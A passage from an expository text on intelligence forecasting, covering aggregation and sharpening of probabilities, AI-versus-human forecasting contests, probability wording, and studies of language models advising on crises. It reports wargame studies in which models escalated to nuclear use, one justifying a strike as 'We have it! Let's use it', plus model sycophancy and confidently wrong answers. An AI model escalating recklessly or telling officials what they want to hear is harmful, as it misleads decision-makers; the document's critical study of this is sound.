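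Prediction markets, in which participants trade on outcomes and the price serves as the forecast, are less clearly better than written assessments. One comparison concluded that the US intelligence community's internal market was more accurate than its reports. Because the reports contained few numbers, the researchers had people read them and estimate the probabilities they implied. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* objects that these estimates closely followed the readers' own opinions. The readers' forecasts, updated after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market.

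### Correcting probabilities that don't add up

An agency can improve some sets of probabilities without knowing anything about the subject. If an analyst gives three rival explanations probabilities of 60%, 40% and 30%, the smallest correction that makes them add up to 100% takes 10 points off each, leaving 50%, 30% and 20%.

Applying this correction to the estimates of the 50 British analysts in the tribes experiment reduced the average error per tribe, measured against the answer from Bayes' rule, from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging all 50 corrected estimates reduced it to 9, and averaging just two or three gave most of that improvement. Giving more weight to analysts whose original estimates were more coherent was slightly less accurate than weighting everyone equally, although it had helped in an earlier experiment with general-knowledge questions.

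These gains are smaller than they look. Someone who knew nothing and wrote 25% for every tribe would have been off by 13.5 points, less than the typical analyst even after correction. Averaging pulls scattered numbers toward the middle, and it reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. Averaging the analysts' answers still had a real benefit, because the averages ranked the tribes more accurately as the groups grew, which did not happen with random numbers.

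### When to sharpen an average

Sharpening moves a probability away from 50%. The usual method converts it to odds, raises the odds to a power and converts them back:

sharpened probability = *p*ᵃ ÷ (*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

An exponent *a* of 1 changes nothing, and larger exponents push the result closer to 0% or 100%. Mandel and Barnes found that 2.2 worked best for the Canadian forecasts, cutting the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened from 12.7 to 4.2 points. They fitted the exponent to these same forecasts, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller.

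They also tried a version that analysts could apply by hand, replacing each number on the unit's scale with another. This worked nearly as well, but it turned 10% into 0% and 90% into 100%. Such a rule can improve calibration over 1,500 forecasts and still be unacceptable for the most important one, because an analyst who thought a war had a 10% chance of happening would tell the minister that it could not happen.

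For the border team, an exponent of 1.5 lowers the odds from 0.379 to 0.234, a probability of about 19%. On the official US scale, this changes the wording from "unlikely" to "very unlikely".

| | Average, 27.5% | Sharpened, 19% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if the attack comes | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Brier score if it does not | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The sharpened figure loses about three times as much if the attack happens as it gains if it doesn't, so it is the better choice only if the true chance of an attack is below about 23%, halfway between the two estimates.

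Baron, Mellers and colleagues explain in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014) why an average forecast may need to be moved closer to 0% or 100%. Forecasts can't go beyond those limits, so when the right answer is near one of them, random errors mostly push the average toward the middle. Each forecaster who knows that others have information they lack will also rightly hedge, even though the group has that information. If two analysts start at 50% and separate evidence lowers each estimate to 27.5%, someone who had seen both sets of evidence would estimate 13%.

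The border team's base rate for an attack was 15%, and the evidence raised its average estimate to 27.5%. If two analysts had each raised their estimate this much based on entirely separate evidence, combining their evidence would give 45%. The formula would instead give 19%, closer to the base rate, because it assumes that an analyst with no evidence would start at 50%. But the five analysts mostly read the same three reports, so they have little separate evidence to justify moving the average up or down, and the team should leave it at 27.5%.

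Sharpening is justified when an agency has a long record of resolved forecasts from similar teams on similar questions, and those forecasts were too close to 50 percent. The agency should fit the exponent on older forecasts and check it on newer ones. It should also keep the unsharpened figure on file so that later readers can distinguish the analysts' judgment from the formula's adjustment.

### Where AI forecasters stand

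AI forecasters became competitive with the best human ones during 2026. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs a regular contest between its professional forecasters and bots, which mostly search the news and query one or more language models. For each season, the organizers combine the ten professionals into one team and the ten best bots into another. A score of 0 means the two teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals were more accurate.

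| Season | Bots' score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figure, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is effectively a tie. People did a little better in the individual rankings, where professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten. In Metaculus's spring analysis, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were by larger margins.

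The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and AI systems. An AI system came eighth in the summer of 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). A year later, while the contest was still running, *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was in first place and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with one of the forecasting companies, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems went on to finish first and second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and no AI had won the Cup before.

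ForecastBench, a third comparison, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. On its scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering fifty-fifty scores 50. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with the superforecasters. By October the superforecasters' score was 68.9 and the best AI system's was 68.8, according to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and language models without special tuning scored a little over 61. A score of 69 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.10, so even the best forecasters, human or AI, are still far from perfect.

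The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answer different ones now, so comparing them depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. On some questions, ForecastBench also shows forecasters the current prediction market price. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters scored worse than the price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A system that copied the price would have appeared to forecast well, but it couldn't do the same for an intelligence agency's secret questions, which have no public market.

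The contest questions also differ in kind from the minister's. Typical Metaculus questions in the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March. They had clear answers within months, and nobody was trying to deceive the forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI matches the best people on such questions. For Alexander, the open problem is how far that success extends to other kinds of question, such as what would follow if some event happened. The 2026 results give an agency good reason to get an AI estimate for every question it asks, but they are not evidence that the estimate is right about a closed regime's intentions.

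An agency that buys a general-purpose model is also getting a different system from the one that won. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that Metaculus's own bot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a news service attached, came 33rd in the Spring 2026 Cup. Alexander puts general models about six months behind the specialized systems, which break a question into parts, search for evidence on each and combine several models' forecasts. Some also adjust the result. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that corrects language models' tendency to give probabilities too close to 50%. A buyer should ask whether the supplier already makes this correction, because making it twice produces an overconfident forecast.

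### How much different models err together

Averaging the forecasts of a few bots improves accuracy, but adding many more reduces it. In the spring contest, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did clearly worse. In the summer, the team of ten scored −0.26 and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus attributes the decline to weaker bots joining the average, so these results provide little evidence about shared errors. They do show that an agency should select models before it averages them.

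Kim, Garg and colleagues measured shared errors across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so an agency that buys the two best models on the market may not get an independent second opinion. The study used test questions with known answers. Forecasting errors may overlap less, or they may overlap more because most forecasting bots read the same news.

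Adding a less accurate model can therefore improve an average more than adding a more accurate one. Suppose the forecasts of an agency's main model are typically off by 15 points. Averaging them with those of an equally accurate model reduces the error only to 14.2 points if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging them with those of a model that is typically off by 18 points, but whose errors are independent, reduces the error to 11.7. At least one successful bot builder in the spring contest included a model because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others'. An agency can measure the correlation itself by giving its candidate models the same resolved questions and comparing their errors.

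People also make different errors than AI systems do. Flahavan reports that Bridgewater's system was less accurate than the consensus on busy prediction markets, but combining its forecast with the market price was more accurate than using the price alone. The system's forecast therefore contained useful information that the price didn't reflect.

The averaging software has to count each source of information once. If twenty sessions of one model all say 15% and the software averages them with the five analysts as equals, the result is 17.5%, and the minister reads "very unlikely". If it first combines the twenty sessions into one estimate, the result is 25%. Neither weighting is certain to be right, but the first gives one model four times the weight of the whole team. The estimates should also be recorded before any discussion among the models or the people.

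### Putting the probability into words

In 1951 US estimators wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year should be considered a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who helped found American intelligence analysis, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent answered that he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his own colleagues, who had agreed to the sentence, what odds each had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

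Ten years after that estimate, US military planners gave the CIA's plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs about a 30% chance of success. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general responsible for the report later said he thought readers would take "fair chance" to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it as encouragement, and the landing failed.

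Kent wanted the services to agree on what each phrase meant, and many of his colleagues resisted. ICD 203 now does it with seven steps, each with two interchangeable terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
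| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

A common scale fixes what a writer means by a probability term, but readers may still understand the term differently. Heuer described an experiment in which 23 NATO officers who were used to intelligence reports read sentences that differed only in the expression of probability. They broadly agreed on what "better than even" meant but disagreed widely about most of the other expressions. The UN's climate panel also uses a fixed scale, and larger experiments have tested how people read its terms. In a study of 24 countries, Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range next to the term.

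Probability scales also differ between countries, which is a problem for readers who work across borders. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale but "a realistic possibility" on the British one, and the two phrases would lead to different discussions in a cabinet meeting.

Words also discard information the analysts had. "Unlikely" covers both 20% and 45%, and a minister might sensibly evacuate an embassy at 45% but not at 20%. When researchers rounded several hundred thousand forecasts from the US tournament to the official terms, the forecasts became less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. Stating a rounded number or a range addresses the usual objection that numbers look more precise than they are. Using a vague word instead does not make the underlying judgment any better founded. The border team could write "unlikely (25–30%)", which gives the minister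 more information than the word alone without implying that anyone can distinguish 27% from 28%.

Language models interpret probability words roughly as people do, but their own beliefs affect their readings more. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belem and colleagues gave ten models statements in which someone expressed uncertainty about a claim, and asked how probable that person thought the claim was. Seven of the models gave numbers similar to people's, but the models' answers shifted more than people's did depending on whether the claim was actually true. A model that summarizes a dissenting analyst could make the same error and report the dissent as weaker than it was. Zhou and colleagues found in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) that models seldom expressed uncertainty without being asked, and that when they were asked to state their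 confidence, 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Those models are old and newer ones may do better, but an agency should check before it lets a model choose the words.

It is simpler to have the AI adviser store each probability as a number, and an ordinary program look up the matching term and print both, than to let the adviser choose the term. The program can then search the text for "could", "might" and "cannot rule out", which apply to nearly everything, and prompt the analyst to supply a number or delete the sentence. It should repeat the search after any model has edited the draft for style. A human or machine editor may change "an attack is unlikely" to "we do not expect an attack" without noticing that the meaning has changed.

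### Likelihood and confidence

The likelihood of an event is separate from an analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. Anyone can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. If a source of unknown reliability reports that a general has been arrested, an analyst may also say 50%, but with low confidence, because one phone call could move the estimate to 5% or 95%.

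Confidence and likelihood are easy to confuse. "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" may sound like a promise that there will be none, and "we have low confidence that they will attack" sounds like a low probability of attack. ICD 203 therefore forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. In an essay published by Centrum Balticum, a Finnish research center, a specialist in British intelligence says that commanders may see confidence or precision that the analysts never intended. He recommends a common vocabulary for both probability and confidence, such as the British services use.

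Labels such as "moderate confidence" help little on their own, because the minister can't tell from them what information is missing. The border analysts know which entry in their table matters most, so they can show the minister how far the estimate would move if that entry changed. The chance of an attack is 19% if this army takes blood supplies on 20% of its exercises instead of 10%, and 36% if it takes them on 5%.

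An AI adviser can derive its stated confidence from such calculations. A language model's self-reported confidence is a poor substitute, and so is the spread of its answers across repeated sessions.

### What has to accompany the number

A probability is much less useful without its context, and software that extracts key judgments for a daily briefing can drop every caveat. The probability should therefore appear in the same block of text as its sources and their dates, the disagreement behind it, and what would change it, so that they are all copied together.

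Dates are the easiest of these to leave out. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) says that press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, which supplies the targeting system US forces used, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the cause remains unsettled.

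An AI adviser should show the age of the oldest evidence a judgment depends on, as well as the date of the draft, because a text written this morning can rely on a photograph from years ago. It can also set an expiry period for each kind of evidence, such as a week for troop positions and several years for the length of a runway, and mark the judgment for review when any of its evidence expires.

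The average also hides disagreement. Five analysts who all said 27.5% and five who ranged from 10% to 45% can have the same average, but the second group's estimates show the minister that competent people read the evidence differently. The text should give the range and the reason for the outlying views, which President Obama lacked before the Abbottabad raid.

For the minister, the result might read as follows, with invented dates and an invented reason for the dissent:

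> An attack within 60 days is unlikely (25–30%). Five analysts' estimates range from 10% to 45%. The highest comes from an analyst who believes the government is concealing a call-up of reservists. Our confidence is low because we do not know how often this army takes blood supplies on exercises. The images of the field hospitals are three days old, and our information on the reservists is two weeks old. A confirmed call-up would raise the estimate to about 80%. Evidence that the army takes blood supplies on one exercise in five would lower it to about 20%.

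The last paragraph was produced from the same table as the estimate, by changing one entry at a time. It also lets the reader hold the analysts to what they wrote. If a call-up begins next week and the analysts still write "unlikely" in the next assessment, the minister can ask why. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue for adding this kind of forecasting discipline to existing techniques, including carefully designed questions and explicit probabilities. The 60-day limit is part of that discipline, because without a deadline nobody could ever say that the estimate had been wrong.

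## Testing policy options before a decision

A minister reads that an attack within 60 days is unlikely (25–30%) and asks what to do. An intelligence analyst would traditionally leave that question to diplomats, soldiers and the minister's own staff, but an AI adviser will answer it in seconds.

### Estimates and advice

An estimate describes what is happening or will probably happen. Advice also depends on what the minister wants and how bad each outcome would be. Suppose that evacuating the embassy does 1 unit of harm, in lost money and goodwill, and that leaving the staff there during an attack would do 5. Evacuation then does less harm on average if the chance of an attack is above one in five, so at 27.5% the minister should evacuate. If an attack would do only 3 units of harm, the threshold rises to one in three and the staff should stay, even though the evidence from the border is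 the same.

Intelligence services estimate what is likely to happen but stop short of recommending policy, for two reasons. Weighing the costs of a policy is the job of people whom voters can remove, and analysts who have recommended a policy may find it hard to report that it is failing. But an estimate can depend on which policy is chosen. Sending air defenses to a threatened neighbor, for example, might deter an attack or provoke one, so a minister needs to know how likely an attack is under each option. Analysts can estimate that without saying which option they prefer.

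People ask AI advisers for an assessment and a plan at the same time. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, imagine a staff officer who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter Moscow. If one prompt produces both the assessment and the plan, nobody can tell whether the plan influenced the assessment. It is safer to finish and save the assessment first, then work on the plan in a separate session.

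### The premortem and what-if analysis

In a premortem, a technique devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader asks the team to assume that the plan has gone ahead and failed badly. Each member writes down reasons for the failure, and the team then changes the plan to deal with the most serious ones. Loyal colleagues tend to say no when a leader asks whether a plan could fail, but assuming the failure makes finding problems part of their job.

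Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem technique in 2010 on 178 university students, who assessed a lockdown plan for the H1N1 flu. Collins reports in *The premortem* that imagining the plan had failed reduced the students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons or only cons did. When the students then worked out solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

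The experiment measured the students' confidence, but not whether the plan improved or whether they had found the real risks. Lower confidence is useful only if people were too confident to begin with. The Canadian analysts were underconfident, though they were forecasting events and had no plan of their own to defend. The premortem is therefore an easy way to collect objections, but an agency shouldn't treat a completed one as proof that a plan is sound.

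What-if analysis starts by assuming that an unlikely event has happened, rather than that one's own plan has failed. The team picks a trigger for the event, works backward through what must have happened at each stage, and lists signs that events are following that path. In the border case, the team might suppose that the country attacked a week after the air defenses arrived. Perhaps its leader concluded that an attack would soon become impossible, in which case collectors should watch for units moving forward while the equipment is still at sea.

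A detailed story can seem more probable than it is. If it has four steps, and each has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the whole story has a 24% chance of coming true. There seems to be no published experiment on whether what-if analysis improves forecasts. The team should keep the list of signs from the analysis but leave the probability estimate unchanged.

A language model can do both exercises in a minute, but it will produce thirty reasons for failure as readily for a good plan as for a bad one, so the length of the list is little evidence of the plan's quality. For each reason, the analyst should ask the model what the first visible sign of the failure would be and which change to the plan would prevent it.

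### Playing the adversary

In role-playing, people act as the parties to a conflict and interact until they reach a decision, which serves as the forecast. Armstrong (2001), in *Role Playing*, advises choosing players who somewhat resemble the people they represent and matching the key features of the real situation.

Having people act out the roles in a conflict can predict decisions more accurately than unaided judgment. An article from Knowledge at Wharton describes a comparison across five conflicts. People who read about each conflict and used their own judgment predicted 27% of the decisions correctly, no better than chance. Twenty-one game theorists got 28% right. When 352 students acted out the roles, 61% of the predictions were correct. Green later checked whether the choice of conflicts had put the game theorists at a disadvantage by adding three of the kinds they preferred, and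 the game theorists did better than before. *Assessing Game Theory* (2012), a commentary on Green's research, reports that role-playing had half the error rate of unaided judgment on average and improved accuracy in five of six situations.

Imagining oneself in the adversary's position does not produce the same benefit as acting out the conflict. In *Role Thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2011) asked people to think through how each party in nine conflicts would see the situation, then predict its decision. The participants included 27 postgraduates at a naval school and students without their experience. Their accuracy did not improve, whereas groups of novices who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. Presumably the interaction helps because one person can't easily work out how each side will react to the other's reactions.

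Sixty percent accuracy still means four wrong forecasts in ten. The researchers studied only a handful of conflicts, and some were already over, so whoever described the roles could have known which details mattered. An analyst studying a closed regime has to describe its leader without that hindsight. Knowledge at Wharton's *role playing as a forecasting tool* also describes senior US officers who role-played the bombing of North Vietnam and found that not bombing would work better than limited or full-scale bombing. The government ignored the result, but nobody can know how the war would have gone without the bombing.

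### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also had models interact with one another in games, mostly to study escalation. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, set up a game in which one model ran all eight invented countries. On each of 14 simulated days, the countries exchanged messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. The researchers ran the game ten times for each of five models in each of three starting situations.

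Every model escalated at the start, even when no country had attacked another, and none de-escalated significantly during the game. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26, and about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. A version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches models to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time, and one of its written explanations was "We have it! Let's use it." These models are long out of date, and the instructions gave some countries conflicting goals.

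Elbaum and Panter reran the peaceful scenario with a small open model, Mistral 7B. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Instructing it to consider de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But if a short instruction can reduce escalation this much, another could probably increase it. They also did not measure whether the countries that escalated less achieved their aims.

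Judging whether a model escalates too much requires knowing what people would do. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Of the 21 possible actions over two rounds, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose 10, and GPT-4o chose 9, so the more capable models were not better at simulating the experts.

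Unlike members of real teams, members of the simulated teams rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss the options. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices. When the briefing included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often.

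Newer models escalated too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move and announced an intention, then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons. No model used any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

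Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) to 900 (beyond a threat of strategic strikes), on a scale where 1,000 is full nuclear war. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Full nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times a rule that simulates accidents turned a smaller strike or a warning by GPT-5.2 into full nuclear war.

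### How country names and wording change the recommendation

Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI took a simpler approach and asked models to recommend one option from a list. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), they gave seven models 400 scenarios and varied the countries involved, which produced about 66,000 questions. When there were only two options, three of the models advised the United States and Britain to use force in more than half of the escalation scenarios. No model did so for China, Russia or India. The results were mostly the same when the researchers compared only the scenarios shared by all five countries.

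Gemini 1.5 Pro looked aggressive when it had to choose between force and no force, but it usually recommended threatening force when that was also an option. An official who gives an AI adviser only two options may therefore get a more extreme recommendation than one who gives it three.

The same group put 151 nuclear scenarios to eight newer models and collected about 380,000 answers (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, 2026). In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, and most of these were threats. Seven of the eight models chose such options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often when the researchers added sentences saying that the state's survival was at stake and that a nuclear strike was a possible response.

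Much of the variation had no such cause. The researchers asked every question five times with the options in random order, and the models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Even a model that picks one option 70% of the time will give five identical answers only about 17% of the time. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model tends to recommend, and an official who asks once may act on an answer the model would not have repeated.

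Neither benchmark has correct answers, so a difference between countries is not necessarily bias. North Korea, for example, has fewer conventional options than the United States. But a country's name can affect how a model describes the facts. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tests this by swapping the countries in otherwise identical conflicts and comparing how a model classifies the action legally, rates its severity and defends each side. A model might call the same conduct a "security operation" by one country and an "invasion" by another, and a minister who reads "invasion" will consider different responses.

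The language a model reasons in can change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a nuclear power whose opponent could not strike back. When that power was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs in English and in no runs in Japanese. With the English prompt, telling it to write out all its analysis in English raised the rate to 93%, while telling it to reason in Japanese produced a rate of 37%. Five of the other models recommended a launch in nearly every condition, regardless of language.

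### Why a game is not advice

These games reward escalation. In Payne's, the side that escalates further gains territory, and a side that gains enough territory wins. Touchent designed the scenario so that launching always won without risk, and told the models in the prompt that their leaders expected them to win. A model that launches under those rules may just be following the game's incentives. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in a board game, partly because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. A 95% rate of nuclear use in a game therefore doesn't mean that a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a minister who asked for advice.

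Models can sound quite different when they discuss real events. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) followed models' assessments of a war as it unfolded and found that they did not default to predicting catastrophe. The models increasingly focused on risks such as disrupted energy supplies. This is only partly reassuring, because they were assessing the war rather than recommending what to do about it.

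The objection is weaker against the CSIS benchmarks, where the models had to make a recommendation and had nothing to win. The models' answers still depended on country names, added sentences and the number of options. Real requests also come with goals and deadlines, and "we have to respond by Friday" is similar to the deadlines in Payne's scenarios. The games are a poor guide to how often a model would recommend force in practice, but they are useful for finding which changes to a prompt can alter its recommendation. An agency has to find out which of these changes affect its own model, since none of these studies covers the newest models.

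### Asking an AI adviser for options

In the border case, the analyst should ask for several options, including doing nothing, without asking which is best. Each option needs its own estimate of the risk of an attack, a way it could fail and an early sign of that failure. With invented entries, the result might look like this:

| Option | Chance of an attack within 60 days | How it could fail | Early sign of failure |
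|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing new | 25–30% | The leader takes silence as consent | State media report that nobody objects |
| Warn the leader privately | 20–30% | Subordinates soften the message | The reply ignores the main point |
| Send air defenses to the neighbor | 15–35% | The leader attacks before they are ready | Units move forward within days |
| Evacuate the embassy | 25–35% | The leader concludes that nobody will intervene | Officials publicly welcome the departure |

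The range is widest for the air defenses because they could either deter the leader or provoke an attack. A minister who can't accept the worst case might prefer a private warning, even though the two ranges have the same midpoint. The table doesn't show how much risk to accept, so the minister has to decide that.

If the minister also wants a recommendation, the analyst should ask the model for one at least ten times in fresh sessions, with the options in a different order each time. The analyst then repeats the test, changing one feature at a time, such as the deadline, the language or the names of the countries. Suppose the model recommends sending air defenses in nine of ten runs with the real names, but in three of ten with "Country A" and "Country B". Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The real names may have led the model to use a relevant fact, for example that this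 leader backed down after a similar deployment ten years ago. The analyst can check that fact and add it to the anonymous version. If the gap remains, the recommendation probably depends on the name itself, and the analyst should tell the minister so.

The analyst should also put the same question to models from different developers. If the answers differ, the reasons given for them show the minister where the decision depends on judgment. Agreement is less informative, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

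A simulated adversary is useful for finding moves that nobody had considered, but it is never evidence of what the real one intends. Payne's briefings described one leader as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, so a model that plays the role unpredictably is only following its briefing. The simulated players in Lamparth and colleagues' game did not follow their assigned personalities at all. The analyst learns nothing new about the real leader in either case. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) is more careful because it compares models' moves in a dispute over Greenland with how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. But even a close match would describe governments in general rather than the particular government being simulated.

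The software should label simulated moves as simulated and keep them out of the evidence table. If a simulated leader responds to a shipment of air defenses by attacking the port where it is due to arrive, a minister should ask whether the port is protected. The estimated chance of an attack should stay the same until someone finds evidence from the real country.

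## Protecting advice from what its recipient wants to hear

Suppose the minister in the border case has told parliament that the troops are only there for an exercise. Everyone working on the next assessment then knows which answer the minister would welcome. Politicization means distorting intelligence to suit a policy or the people behind it. Language models have a similar tendency, called sycophancy, to put agreeing with or pleasing the user ahead of accuracy.

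### How politicization works

A direct order is the easiest form of pressure to recognize. In *What They Want to Hear*, Curlee (2026) recalls being a junior analyst in Baghdad in March 2005 when a general sat down at Curlee's laptop, deleted a graph of rising attacks and demanded a printout for a call with the president. Curlee printed the document without the graph.

Selective questions are harder to object to. A minister can ask on Monday what evidence points to an exercise, ask again on Wednesday, and never ask what evidence points to an attack. Each answer may be accurate, but the file fills up with evidence for only one explanation. Leaders can also bypass the analysts. In July 2026, by Curlee's account, the White House published raw reports to support the president's claim that China had interfered in the 2020 election, although the intelligence services' joint assessment contradicted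 that claim.

Analysts can censor themselves without any further action by the minister. An analyst who has seen a colleague lose a job over an unwelcome judgment may write "possible" where the evidence supports "likely", and sincerely regard this as caution. Such self-censorship is very hard to prove, because nobody can count the warnings that analysts decided not to write.

The accusation of politicization is also easy to misuse. Curlee cites the scholar Richard Betts, who observed that analysts and policymakers often accuse each other of it when they dislike a conclusion. A minister may have a good reason to ask analysts to look again, but the request becomes politicization when the minister also tells them what to find.

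### Distance and relevance

American analysts have argued for more than 70 years about how close they should be to the people they serve. Sherman Kent wanted them to keep their distance to protect their objectivity. An analyst who travels with a minister learns which answers are welcome and may start giving them in order to be invited again.

Robert Gates, a later head of the CIA, warned of the opposite failure, in which policymakers ignore analysis that doesn't address their questions. If the cabinet is deciding whether to evacuate the embassy, even an excellent paper on the neighboring country's army is useless if it arrives after the decision. An analyst who works far from policymakers may not even know that the cabinet is considering an evacuation.

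Mark Lowenthal, a writer on intelligence, compares the boundary between analysts and policymakers to a semipermeable membrane. Questions and information should cross it freely, but analysts shouldn't promote policies and policymakers shouldn't dictate conclusions. An analyst who works closely enough with a minister to learn what the minister has to decide will usually also learn what the minister hopes to hear. An AI adviser's operators choose the text it reads, so they can tell it about the decision without revealing which answer the minister wants.

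### The Venezuela assessment

The US safeguards faced a severe test in 2025, when the White House asked the National Intelligence Council whether Venezuela's government was directing Tren de Aragua, a criminal gang. The answer mattered legally because the Alien Enemies Act lets the government remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it.

CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request* recounts what followed. In late February the council concluded that the government was not directing the gang. President Trump invoked the act on March 15, and five days later the New York Times reported the council's conclusion. Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, then told the council's chairman to "rethink" the assessment and asked for one that reflected "basic common sense". In April he asked for a rewrite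 "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS", according to emails that Savage, Barnes and Haberman described in the New York Times. The council's second memo, dated April 7, kept the main conclusion. In May Gabbard dismissed the acting chairman, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

According to AP, Gabbard's office said it had fired them because they opposed the president, but gave no examples. The office described the dismissals as part of an effort to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. The Washington Examiner's *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* adds that officials cited whistleblower complaints accusing Collins of undermining Trump's agenda. A spokesperson called the Times's account of the emails false.

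CSIS also offers an innocent explanation for the request. Officials had new interviews with detained migrants, and Kent may have wanted the council to consider them. The interviews would justify a second look, but they would not justify the reason given in the April email, which was to protect the president and the director.

The memo shows that recorded dissent can work. The FBI believed that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate and using them as proxies. The council printed this view in the FBI's own words and explained over half a page how analysts had judged the law enforcement sources. The FBI's view was closer to the administration's position than the majority view was, so the practice of recording dissent can preserve partial support for a government's claims as well as objections to them.

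### The CIA's retractions

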